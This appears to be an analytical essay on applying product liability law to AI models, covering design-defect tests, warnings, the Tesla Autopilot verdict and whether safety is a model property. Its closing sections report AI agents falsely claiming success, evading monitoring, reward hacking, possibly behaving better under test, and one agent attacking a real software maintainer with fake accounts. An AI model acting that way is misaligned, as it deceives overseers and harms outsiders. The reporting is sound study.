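Wertheimer's objection seems logically right. Although an alternative design is good evidence that a danger was unnecessary, the lack of one is no evidence that the danger was worth accepting. Henderson and Twerski have the stronger argument about institutions, as *Kelley* illustrates. The Maryland judges could describe a Saturday Night Special but could not define one, so manufacturers would have learned which guns counted only through individual jury verdicts. A board solved that problem by publishing a list, but the legislature created the board only after the court had acted,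 which is roughly how Bogus thought courts and legislatures should work together.

Bogus's argument about prices holds only if the maker can pay for the damage, which is a serious gap where AI is concerned. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with assets of less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in damage, while the other is more profitable but carries a 1% risk of causing $5 trillion. Under strict liability either disaster would bankrupt the company, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. For harms on that scale, paying afterwards cannot replace deciding beforehand whether and how to release the model.

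### The test for prescription drugs

Section 6(c) of the 1998 Restatement sets a separate design test for prescription drugs and medical devices. A product of either kind is defective in design only if its foreseeable risks are so great, compared with its foreseeable therapeutic benefits, that reasonable and informed health-care providers would not prescribe it "for any class of patients". If they would prescribe it for even one class, its design is acceptable for everyone, and any remaining complaint must concern warnings or the doctor's decision.

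Thalidomide is an example of a drug the rule protects. Around 1960, doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for nausea and sleeplessness, and thousands of babies were born with severely malformed limbs. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not approved it then. In 1998 the agency approved the same molecule for a painful skin complication of leprosy, but required doctors and pharmacists to register and women who could become pregnant to take regular pregnancy tests. Under section 6(c) the drug's design is not defective, although giving it to a pregnant woman for nausea would be indefensible.

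Few courts have accepted the section. The Supreme Court of Nebraska rejected it in *Freeman v. Hoffman-La Roche* (2000), a case about the acne drug Accutane, partly because it found little support for the test in earlier decisions and thought the test would let almost every drug pass. The second objection is hard to dispute, because a company could sell a drug to millions of people who should never take it and defend the design by pointing to a few hundred who should.

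Courts can also condemn a whole drug under negligence law. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), a case about a diet drug, the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held that a company breaches its duty of care if it markets a drug that it knows, or should know, is "too harmful to be used by anyone". Ramakrishnan cites the case against Gabriel Weil, a law professor who argues that negligence covers only the precautions a developer takes and cannot condemn the decision to release a dangerous model. *Lance* suggests that negligence can cover that decision, though Ramakrishnan acknowledges that judges sometimes refuse to hear claims that merely making a product was negligent, because they doubt their own competence or defer to the legislature.

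### A similar test for AI models

Under a rough adaptation of section 6(c) to AI, a model would be defective as a whole only if a reasonable and informed developer would not give it to any class of users, for any purpose, under any safeguards. This test is attractive because an assessor who wanted to condemn a model would first have to explain why even the narrowest and best-protected deployment available was unacceptable.

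One difficulty is that a drug's main risks and benefits usually fall on the same patient, while a model's harms may fall on bystanders. Ramakrishnan describes a case in which the court considered only users. Victims of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, in which the attackers used fertiliser as an explosive, sued a fertiliser manufacturer. A federal appeals court dismissed the design claim because the victims had not shown that the product was less safe than a farmer would expect. If courts also considered only users when applying the rule to AI, they would approve a model that served its users well, even though some of those users might be criminals. Courts therefore have to count harm to outsiders when they judge a model for each class of users.

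The other difficulty is that nobody prescribes a model. A doctor examines the patient, knows the diagnosis and risks losing a licence for reckless prescribing. A company that sells access to a model may know little more than a customer's name, payment details and stated purpose. Under section 6(c), the danger to patients who should not take a drug does not make its design defective, because someone is expected to keep the drug from them. If nobody can confine a model to the users who should have it, the fact that such users exist is no reason to release it.

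A better version would count a class of users only if the developer can restrict the model to that class, and would include the risk that the restriction fails. Suppose a model finds security flaws in hospital software. If only vetted hospital security teams have access, it prevents $300 million of losses a year. There is a 1% chance each year that criminals steal a copy and do $10 billion of damage, an expected loss of $100 million. Limited access is therefore worth $200 million a year. If the developer opens the model to everyone, the benefits rise to $1 billion a year, but the chance of the same damage rises to 20%, an expected loss of $2 billion. Open access would therefore do more harm than good, but the model is not defective as a whole, because limited access is still worthwhile.

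Now suppose the chance of theft under limited access is 5%. The expected loss becomes $500 million, so limited access fails too. If no better-protected deployment exists, the assessor should condemn the model, even though its weights haven't changed. The break-even chance of theft is 3%, so the verdict on the whole model depends on how well the most careful customers can guard it. As with the other catastrophic risks, nobody could estimate the chance of theft very precisely.

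The rule would still clear nearly every model, just as section 6(c) clears nearly every drug. That is tolerable for drugs because approval, prescribing and labelling provide most of the protection, but it would be tolerable for AI only if somebody could enforce limits on deployment.

### A ban on one use of a device

Regulators have faced the same choice between banning a whole product and banning only some of its uses, and sometimes the law has prevented them from making it. The Judge Rotenberg Educational Center, a residential school in Massachusetts for people with severe developmental and behavioural disabilities, used a device that gave some residents electric shocks to stop them from injuring themselves or attacking others. In March 2020 the FDA banned the use of such devices to treat self-injury and aggression, citing psychological harm, pain and burns. It left similar devices legal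 for other purposes, such as helping people to stop smoking.

The school and some residents' families sued. In *Judge Rotenberg Educational Center v. FDA* (2021), the federal appeals court in Washington struck down the ban by two votes to one. Congress had given the FDA power to ban a device that posed an unreasonable and substantial risk. But another provision stopped the agency from interfering with a doctor's decision to use any "legally marketed" device for any condition. The majority reasoned that the device was legally marketed because it was legal for smokers, so doctors could also use it to treat self-injury. On that reading, the FDA could ban the device for every use or not at all. Chief Judge Srinivasan dissented because he thought the power to ban a device for every use included the power to ban it for one.

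Under the ruling, the FDA would have had to take the device away from smokers too in order to protect the school's residents, although it had made no finding against that use. In December 2022 Congress changed the statute to let the agency ban a device for one or more intended uses. A device banned for a particular use no longer counts as legally marketed for it. In March 2024 the agency used the new power to propose the same ban again.

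The case is a warning for legislators drafting powers over AI. An official who can only ban a model entirely or permit it entirely will sometimes ban too much, and will probably more often do nothing, because a ban would burden harmless users too heavily.

### One verdict for a chemical, or one for each use

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has not settled whether to judge a chemical as a whole or to judge each use separately. A 2016 amendment to the Toxic Substances Control Act requires it to decide whether a chemical presents an unreasonable risk "under the conditions of use", meaning the ways people foreseeably make, handle, use and dispose of it. That wording allows either approach.

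In 2017 the US Environmental Protection Agency chose to judge each use of a chemical separately. In its 2020 evaluation of methylene chloride, a solvent found in paint strippers, it found an unreasonable risk in 47 of 53 conditions of use. In 2021 the agency said it would switch to a single judgment for each chemical, and it wrote that approach into a rule in May 2024. In September 2025, under a new administration, it proposed returning to separate judgments for each use.

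The argument for a single verdict on a chemical is that exposures add up. Someone may breathe in a solvent at work and again while stripping furniture at home, and two uses that each look acceptable can be dangerous together. But a company that uses a chemical safely has good reason to object when the government labels the chemical an unreasonable risk, and separate verdicts show more precisely what needs to change. Both arguments apply to AI models. A model might give an attacker a little help with each of several steps, none of them alarming alone, and an assessor who judged each use separately could miss the total. But a hospital could not tell from a single label whether its own use was safe.

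Whether a regulator judges a whole chemical or each of its uses matters less than the argument over it suggests, because a regulator can condemn the whole chemical without banning every use. In 2022 the EPA declared that methylene chloride as a whole presented an unreasonable risk. Its 2024 rule ended all consumer uses and most industrial ones, but allowed several, including laboratory work and the production of certain refrigerants, to continue with strict protection for workers. An AI assessor could likewise add up a model's risks across all its uses before choosing which of them to stop.

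### When a verdict on a whole product lasts

Some bans on whole products have lasted. Lawn darts are heavy, pointed darts that players throw at a ring on the grass. In 1970 US regulators stopped companies from selling them as toys. Adults could still buy them as a game, with warnings on the package, but children kept playing with them. By the late 1980s, lawn darts had sent about 6,100 people, most of them children, to emergency departments over eight years, and three children had died. In December 1988 the Consumer Product Safety Commission banned the darts entirely, and the ban is still in force. Regulators had years of evidence that their earlier attempt to control the use had not worked. The darts also had only one, trivial purpose and many harmless substitutes.

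Asbestos was far more useful, and removing it took much longer. The EPA banned most asbestos products in 1989 after about ten years of work. In 1991 the Fifth Circuit overturned most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, largely because the agency had not shown that less burdensome measures would fail or adequately examined the dangers of substitutes. Henderson and Twerski thought courts could not answer questions much like these, and here a specialised agency had failed to answer them to a court's satisfaction. In 2016 Congress dropped the requirement to choose the least burdensome measure. In March 2024 the EPA banned chrysotile, the only form of asbestos that US companies still imported, and gave some of them up to 12 years to stop using it. The agency said in 2025 that it would reconsider the ban, then dropped that plan within weeks.

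Legislatures or agencies imposed all the bans that lasted, and they could define the product and allow exceptions or time to adjust. The definition matters because sellers look for ways around it. Federal law had restricted imports of cheap handguns since 1968, but Rohm, the German company that designed the revolver used to shoot Kelley, had a subsidiary that assembled it in Miami. A developer could likewise retrain a banned model slightly and release it under another name. A rule that named one set of weights would miss the new version. Extending the rule to every model with similar abilities would require a reliable way to measure those abilities.

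The nearest AI equivalent of a lawn dart or a Saturday Night Special would be a model trained only to write ransomware. It would have almost no legitimate use, and ordinary programming models could do any legitimate work it could. A powerful general-purpose model has more in common with asbestos or thalidomide. If it were too dangerous to release today, that might be because nobody could yet keep it from the wrong users, and better security or stronger safeguards could change that. A ban on such a model would need a procedure for reconsidering it, as the FDA reconsidered thalidomide once doctors had found a use for the drug and a way to keep it from pregnant women.

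## When are warnings and instructions enough?

A product useful enough to stay on sale usually still has some danger, and its maker may have to warn people about it. If nobody can reasonably make the product safer, the 1998 Restatement normally treats an adequate warning as enough. But a warning doesn't excuse a danger that a reasonable redesign would remove.

### What an adequate warning contains

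Under section 2(c) of the Restatement, a product is defective if reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced its foreseeable risks and leaving them out makes it not reasonably safe. Instructions cover how to use the product, while warnings cover the harm it could do to people, including harm that careful use would not prevent, such as an allergic reaction. Manufacturers do not have to warn about obvious or commonly known dangers, partly because trivial warnings make serious ones easier to miss.

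Makers owe warnings mainly to a product's foreseeable users, but others can sue if a missing warning leads to their injury. In one Florida case, a woman blamed her breathing problems on a paint company that had not warned the painters at her workplace about the fumes.

In its *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida collects Florida's rules on how clear a warning must be. A warning should name the serious consequences, such as injury or death, and be forceful enough to make a reasonable person take care in proportion to the danger. Courts also consider how likely the warning is to reach the product's users, so a well-worded warning can fail because of where the maker put it.

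The injured person must also show that a better warning would have prevented the injury, which is hard to prove, especially if the user has died. Many courts therefore presume that the user would have read and followed an adequate warning, unless the maker produces evidence to the contrary. In Florida, the claim usually fails if the user never read the existing warning, because better wording would have changed nothing. The exception is when the maker was to blame for the user not reading it.

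### Redesign before warning

The presumption that people follow warnings determines who must prove what, but it describes people's behavior poorly. The Restatement's rule on design rests on nearly the opposite assumption. Comment l to section 2 requires a maker to adopt a reasonable safer design if a warning would leave a significant part of the risk in place. Users may not see the warning, may be inattentive or may have little reason to comply. A worker who slips while jumping onto a moving garbage truck can lose a foot in the compactor even if he has read the sign telling him to keep clear.

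Roberto Martinez was leaning over a 16-inch Goodrich tyre and inflating it on a 16.5-inch rim when it exploded. A prominent red and yellow label on the tyre prohibited that combination and showed a worker being thrown into the air. Martinez had just taken a 16-inch tyre off the same rim, so he thought the sizes matched. His employer had not given him a working tyre-mounting machine.

Martinez's lawyers accepted that the label was adequate but argued that the bead, the hoop of steel wire that holds a tyre to its rim, was defective. Goodrich's bead had a splice that could break if it was the last part to settle into place. An engineer testified that a thicker single wire, wound by computer, would have prevented the explosion. The technology had been widely available since 1975, and Goodyear had used such a bead since 1977. Goodrich adopted it for some of its tyres in 1991, a year after making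 the one that injured Martinez.

In *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998), Goodrich relied on a comment in the 1965 Restatement that let a seller assume people would heed a warning. Under that comment, a product was not defective if it was safe for people who heeded the warning. The Texas Supreme Court refused to follow the comment and upheld the jury's finding that the tyre was defective. One of Goodrich's engineers had agreed at trial that people may miss a warning but will always encounter the design.

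Four justices dissented. They thought the warning made the tyre reasonably safe, and pointed out that few people had reported accidents with tyres carrying this label. The majority thought this evidence might persuade many juries but did not settle the question. Warnings were still one factor in judging a design.

The imaginary chatbot from earlier causes 20 serious harms a year, each valued at $10 million, and a $50 million redesign would prevent 70% of them. Suppose the developer adds a warning that a quarter of the endangered users read and half of those readers follow. The warning would prevent 2.5 harms, leaving 17.5. The redesign would still prevent 70% of those, a benefit of $122.5 million, so the present design would still be defective. The warning would have to prevent about 13 of the 20 harms before the redesign stopped being worth its cost.

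### Can a developer leave the warning to its customer?

Many people use an AI model through a product that another company built on the developer's API. Three doctrines let a supplier rely on someone further down the supply chain, but each only partly fits this arrangement.

Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a drug maker normally warns the doctor rather than the patient, because the doctor decides who should take the drug. If no doctor makes an individual decision, as in some mass vaccination programmes, the maker may have to warn patients directly. The doctrine suits a model that drafts reports for a radiologist, who checks each one before anyone acts on it. It does not suit a start-up's companion chatbot, because nobody at the company assesses each user and the company earns more when more people use the product.

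The sophisticated user doctrine removes the duty to warn people who already know of the danger, or who should know of it from their training. In 2008 the Supreme Court of California applied it to an air-conditioning technician who had inhaled a toxic gas that forms when refrigerant is heated, a danger trained technicians could be expected to know about. The same court held in 2016 that a supplier can sometimes leave it to a knowledgeable business customer to warn people further down the supply chain, but only if the supplier actually and reasonably relies on the customer to do so.

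A bank's software engineers know that language models invent facts, so a developer hardly needs to tell them. But they can't know what the developer found when testing a particular model unless it publishes the results. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill from a group that campaigns on AI risk, describes developers' access to training data and evaluation results as "functionally exclusive". That seems a little strong, since outside evaluators and customers also run tests, but the developer will usually know far more than a customer. The doctrine should therefore cover general weaknesses of language models and leave the developer responsible for disclosing those specific to its own model.

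The component-part rule, in section 5 of the Restatement, protects companies that supply parts or materials for other companies' products. The supplier is liable if the component is defective, or if the supplier substantially participated in fitting it into a product and the combination is defective. DuPont, for example, sold Teflon to a company that used it in jaw implants, which broke down inside patients. Courts refused to hold DuPont liable because Teflon was a sound material with many safe uses and DuPont had not designed the implant.

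A general-purpose model resembles Teflon in this respect. If a factory connects a text model to its chemical valves without telling the developer, the factory made the dangerous decision. But a model that encourages users to harm themselves is defective before any customer builds on it. A developer whose engineers help a customer adapt the model may also be participating in the design. DuPont lost control of its Teflon once it sold it, whereas a developer that offers a model through an API runs the model for every request, and can often see how customers are using it and cut them off. That weakens the case for treating the developer as a distant supplier.

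The model bill would go further than these doctrines. It would treat the developer as the manufacturer unless someone else had substantially altered the model, and ordinary fine-tuning and prompting would not count. A model could be defective if the developer failed to give distributors, deployers and end users adequate guidance about a risk it should have known of. The bill would also void contracts that require a deployer to cover the developer's liability under it. The duty to give deployers usable documentation is the easiest part to defend, because the developer already has the test results and sharing them takes little effort.

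### A driver who ignored the instructions

On 25 April 2019, George McGee drove his Tesla Model S through a stop sign in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph. He hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two pedestrians, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

McGee was using Autopilot, which steered the car and controlled its speed but required him to watch the road. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that kind of road, but he had overridden the limit by pressing the accelerator. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car detected the stop sign, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but did not sound an alert or brake.

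Tesla told drivers in the owner's manual to use the steering feature only on highways and limited-access roads, but the software let them turn it on along two-lane county roads like this one. If Autopilot detected too much inattention, it recorded a "strikeout" and stopped working for a time. McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months. After a strikeout, he often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and turned Autopilot on again. Tesla had records of all this, so it would have had trouble arguing that such misuse was unforeseeable.

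Angulo and the family of Benavides sued, arguing that Autopilot should have refused to engage on roads it was not designed for, should have monitored drivers better, and should have warned McGee or braked. In June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom sent these design claims to a jury. She dismissed a manufacturing defect claim because nothing suggested that McGee's car differed from Tesla's design. The plaintiffs had asked her to wait because experts had not yet decided how to classify mistakes in AI software, but she was not persuaded.

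Tesla argued that it had no duty to warn because everyone knows it is dangerous to drive without looking. Bloom thought the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision, and that this was less obvious given the product's name and the claims of Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk. In a German survey that Tesla commissioned, 47 of 675 drivers thought the car could drive itself. McGee knew that he was responsible for driving, but he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes.

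The messages on the car's screen told McGee to keep his hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. They did not mention injury or death, so Bloom classed them as instructions rather than warnings. The manual mentioned both, but McGee had never read it. Not reading the manual would usually defeat a claim in Florida, but an expert had testified that the electronic manual was hard to access, so Bloom left it to the jury to decide whether Tesla was to blame for McGee not reading it.

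### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla owed roughly $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out that the result depended on who was hurt. Most people who have died in Autopilot crashes were the drivers, and in most states a driver who was 67% at fault would recover nothing. AI models can also injure people who never used them, and a user's misconduct would not necessarily defeat those people's claims.

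Tesla (2025) asked Bloom to overturn the verdict. Its lawyers called McGee the sole cause of the crash and argued that no car in 2019 could have prevented it. The plaintiffs' experts had not named a single car with all the features they wanted. The lawyers also warned that liability would discourage manufacturers from offering safety features, because any such feature may embolden a few reckless drivers while protecting many others.

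The argument about causation is serious, because other drivers had run the same stop sign without Autopilot and the plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone anyway. The argument about discouraging safety features is weaker against a limit on where Autopilot works, because drivers would keep its benefits on the highways it was designed for. Since 2017, General Motors had sold a system that worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to check where the driver was looking. So two of the changes were feasible, although they might not have prevented this crash.

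Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* describes a brief that Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed in support of Tesla that July. The states asked the appeals court to reverse the judgment or at least cap punitive damages at three times Tesla's share of the compensation, a little under $130 million.

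### The Autopilot recall

Federal officials had criticised the same features outside the courtroom. After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot order changes, recommended that carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. It sent the recommendation to six companies, including Tesla, which did not respond.

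The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which can order recalls, conducted its own investigation. It found that Autopilot's controls "did not sufficiently ensure driver attention and appropriate use" and were too weak for how much of the driving the system did. In December 2023, in response to the agency's preliminary findings, Tesla recalled about two million cars and sent them a software update with more alerts and stricter suspensions. The update still didn't confine Autopilot to suitable roads. The agency later opened another investigation into whether the recall was adequate, citing 20 crashes since the recall.

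The agency left Autopilot on the market and concentrated on how Tesla enforced the conditions of use. One of the plaintiffs' experts thought the updated software would probably have suspended McGee from Autopilot that day and so prevented the Key Largo crash. The manual already contained the right rule about roads, so rewriting it would have achieved little.

### System cards, policies and disclaimers

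AI developers give most of their warnings in a few standard forms. A system card is a long report, published with a new model, that covers the model's abilities, test results and known risks. Usage policies list what customers may not do and often set a minimum age. Many chatbots also display a reminder that their answers may be wrong.

A court that followed Bloom's reasoning would probably treat most usage policies as instructions, because they tell people what not to do without explaining what might happen if they do it. A line saying the chatbot can make mistakes describes a danger, but only in general terms. It might be enough for someone checking a date, but it would tell someone relying on the chatbot for medical advice very little about what could go wrong. System cards are much more specific, but their usual readers are researchers, journalists and officials. Like Tesla's manual,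 a system card can contain an accurate warning that never reaches the person in danger.

Anthropic had trouble with such a disclosure when it released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that critics had found a troubling paragraph in the 319-page system card. It disclosed that Anthropic's safeguards weakened answers, without telling the user, when they detected a request connected with advanced AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. Requests about cybersecurity or biology that triggered the safeguards went to a less powerful model, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic estimated that the hidden limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

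The critics argued that a tool should either do what a user asks or tell the user that it won't. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage". Anthropic apologised within about a day. It kept the restriction but made it visible. According to *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the company promised that flagged requests would openly fall back to an older model, Opus 4.8, and that the API would return a reason for each refusal.

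The problem with the disclosure was similar to one in a product liability case, though this was not such a case because nobody reported an injury. A researcher who received a deliberately weak answer had no reason to check it, and a business building on the API could have passed it on to its own customers. A reason returned through the API reaches the business when it is needed, in a form its software can act on. The notice also tells people trying to evade the filter that they have triggered it, but it still seems worthwhile for ordinary users, who would otherwise mistake a restricted answer for the model's best work.

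### Telling users and stopping them

Tesla disclosed its rule about roads but didn't enforce it, while Anthropic enforced a limit that few users knew about. An assessor deciding whether a model is safe to deploy needs to know whether each condition is enforced, which means finding out what happens if a user ignores it.

| Deployment condition | If a user ignores it |
|---|---|
| Risk described in a system card | Nothing |
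| On-screen disclaimer | Nothing |
| Usage policy | Nothing, unless the developer notices and suspends the account |
| Minimum age that users confirm themselves | A false answer gets them in |
| Verified age or identity | No access, unless they defeat the check |
| Filter that blocks certain requests | No answer, unless rewording gets past the filter |
| Tool that the deployer has left out | The system cannot perform the action |

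The conditions in the first four rows tell people what to do or what to expect. Only the conditions in the last three rows resemble a design change, and they prevent the use at least most of the time. Comment l suggests that if the developer could reasonably have used one of them, a sentence in the usage policy should not count as a substitute.

Enforcement can also be too weak to matter. Drivers could override Autopilot's speed limit by pressing the accelerator, and McGee could clear a strikeout by shifting into Park. The model bill accounts for this by providing that a control too impractical to use in realistic conditions does not by itself keep a model from being defective.

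Testers can attack a filter or an age check and report how often it fails. A developer that keeps logs can estimate the equivalent figure for a usage policy, which is the share of users who break it.

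## Is danger a property of the model or of its setting?

Developers need filters and identity checks partly because a model often lacks the information that would show a request is harmful. In *AI safety is not a model property* (March 2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor build on this point to argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can meaningfully ask whether a model is safe without specifying the context in which people will use it. If they are right, it will rarely make sense to judge a model too dangerous for anyone to supply.

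### The argument from missing context

Their main example is phishing. An attacker asks a chatbot to write an email telling an employee about an urgent deadline and asking her to click a link. Nothing in the email is malicious. The harm comes from the web page behind the link, which the attacker never shows to the model. A marketing department might ask for a very similar email.

The argument has five steps:

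1. Whether an output does harm often depends on facts outside the request, such as where a link leads.
2. The user decides which of those facts the model receives, and an attacker can withhold them.
3. A harmful request and a harmless one can therefore look identical to the model.
4. If the model refuses both, it fails honest users. If it answers both, it helps attackers. Better training cannot remove the problem, because the missing facts are not in the request.
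5. Defences against misuse therefore belong mainly outside the model, where attackers use its output. For phishing, that means email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses.

This problem is separate from jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to break its own rules. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers might eventually fix jailbreaks, but an attacker who wants an ordinary email doesn't need one. They make the same point about biology, where most of a would-be terrorist's questions would be about routine laboratory work. They also apply it to disinformation, citing research in which true but misleading stories did about 50 times as much as false ones to increase vaccine hesitancy. A model that never wrote anything false could still supply material for misleading stories.

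They limit the argument mainly to misuse and think it applies less strongly to accidents and to AI systems that game their tasks. They also accept that some content, such as sexual images of children, is harmful whatever anyone does with it. They first listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, but withdrew it after a reader pointed out that a model cannot tell whether the person consented. They still thought it worthwhile for a model to refuse all nude images.

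### When refusing everyone is worthwhile

The exchange about nude images exposes a gap between the fourth and fifth steps. Refusal can be worthwhile even if the model has no way to tell good requests from bad. Suppose that answering an honest request is worth *b*, answering a harmful one costs *h*, and a share *p* of these identical-looking requests is harmful. Refusing them all prevents more harm than it costs if

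**p > b / (b + h)**

The figures in this example are invented. If a work email is worth $1 to an honest user and a phishing email does $1,000 of damage, the model should refuse only if more than about one request in 1,000 comes from a phisher. An answer to a detailed question about making a virus spread more easily might be worth $100 to a legitimate researcher and add $1 billion of expected damage if given to a malicious user. In that case, the model should refuse if more than one request in 10 million is malicious.

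Because *h* is a marginal risk, it falls towards zero if a web search would work as well as the model. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that information about creating pathogens was readily available online. Their judgement was about the models and websites of 2024, and it has to be made again for each more capable model.

The AI policy lawyer Cullen O'Keefe replied within two months in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024). O'Keefe agreed with much of the essay but argued against ruling out either the model or its setting in advance, because some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system or the conditions of deployment, and working out which takes care. This is a modest claim, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already said that training models to refuse was not useless. The two sides differ mostly over how large the exceptions to the essay's thesis are. By the arithmetic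 above, those exceptions include any request where the possible harm is enormous or honest users would lose little from a refusal.

A developer can also remove an ability instead of teaching the model when to withhold it. *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) sorts such limits into three layers, applied to the training data, the weights, and the deployed system through guardrails. If a developer filters the training data so that the model never learns something, the model doesn't have to judge which requests for it to refuse. But honest users lose the ability too. The paper recommends combining the layers because each has weaknesses.

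The missing context can sometimes be supplied. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) accepts that a filter reading only the request will block some harmless requests and allow some harmful ones. It proposes checking users' identities or employers, which are harder to fake than a story in the prompt. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves point out that an analyst reviewing hundreds of requests from one account has far more evidence than a model judging them one at a time. Both measures work only while somebody controls access to the model.

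### Upstream and downstream safety

Engineers who certify aircraft and medical equipment have long worked on much the same principle as Narayanan and Kapoor. McDermid and colleagues call this downstream safety. Engineers start with a hazard in a particular use, such as a syringe pump delivering the wrong dose, and trace the failures that could cause it. They write a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for one application in a defined environment. AI developers mostly practise upstream safety, testing general abilities, such as mounting a cyberattack, without knowing what customers will do with the model.

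Downstream engineers don't consider an ability a hazard in itself. For example, a model that could acquire computing power to run more copies of itself might use them to draw cats or to look for signs of cancer. The car industry lets engineers analyse a part without a specific vehicle in mind, but McDermid and colleagues describe how hard this was even for an electric motor, which has far fewer possible uses than a general-purpose model. One car might have a motor at each wheel and another a single motor on the rear axle, and analysing every possible arrangement took more work than analysing a real design.

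McDermid and colleagues still want to keep upstream testing, because some failures affect many uses at once. When an aircraft engine bursts, fragments can cut power, hydraulic and fuel lines together, so engineers treat it as a special risk. Similar cases for AI include the theft of a model's weights and a fault in one model that disrupts the booking systems for trains, ships and planes on the same day. A shipping regulator could not predict that disruption by studying ships. They would therefore have sector regulators judge particular uses and national AI regulators look for dangers that cross sectors.

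### Misuse, error and unrequested harm

Misuse is only one source of danger. In misuse, the ability is in the model, but the harmful purpose and usually most of the other means are outside it. The argument from missing context works so well for misuse because two people can have the same model and only one of them be dangerous.

A model can also give a wrong answer to someone who relies on it. Suppose 2% of a model's answers about drug doses are wrong. Out of 1,000 answers, a pharmacist who catches 95% of the mistakes misses one, while a patient who catches none misses all 20. The number of injuries depends as much on this checking as on the error rate, which is largely a property of the model. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that it makes sense to study models when the concern is wrong answers, and cite an investigation in which most models often answered election questions incorrectly.

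The third danger is harmful behaviour that the user did not ask for. It arises mainly with agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out long tasks. Vetting users does little to prevent it, because an honest user gets the same agent as everyone else. Limiting what the agent can access does help.

Such behaviour occurs in ordinary work. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success in about 2% of sessions and severe cases of agents evading monitoring in about 2%, though some sessions may have included both. One agent deleted a test that it could not convert, then announced that it had converted the set. Its reasoning mentioned the deletion, so missing context cannot explain the false report. The sessions came from a public dataset and from the research group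 Transluce's own work, so the rates may differ elsewhere.

### The same tasks, different models

If unrequested behaviour came mainly from the setting, different models given the same tasks should behave alike. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which AI security start-up Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a test of this for reward hacking, or cheating to complete a task. Gray Swan ran 20 models through the same 25 scenarios and averaged how often each model cheated. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios covered 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a large file another team was still using and did not report it.

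OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Two newer Google models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6% of runs, so models from the same company can differ greatly. Since the tasks were the same, most of the difference in rates must come from the models.

The figures are less useful as forecasts. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that they stay out of training data, but this also makes it harder for outsiders to judge how realistic they are. A model may also behave better because it recognises a test. Even if the 0.8% rate did hold in real use, a model would still cheat on 8,000 of every million tasks.

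Earlier tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also point to the model, specifically to its training. Every model AISI tested for cheating on hacking exercises tried to cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 9.1% for Claude 4.7 Opus, over 475 runs each. AISI treats such rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some cases. The Decoder reports that AISI thinks the behaviour depends heavily on how developers train a model, "and not just raw capability".

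### Replaying an attack on a real person

In July 2026, AISI ran a hacking exercise in which it asked models to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the developers' cybersecurity filters off. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that in 10 of 122 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Nearly all of these runs involved Claude Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as the public Fable 5 but different safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such action in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt failed, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

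Mythos 5 had called the people it was targeting "personas", which suggested that it might have mistaken a real maintainer for part of the exercise, and that accurate information might have stopped it.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested that explanation for AISI. During long tasks, agents condense their earlier work into a summary and continue from it. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission and added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns while a separate program simulated the internet. They also asked the model directly whether an attack would harm a real person.

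With about four additions, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to answer that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it kept attacking, and it did this in every sample even with all 16 additions. When a section that said not to attack was also added, it kept attacking in only three of 25 samples.

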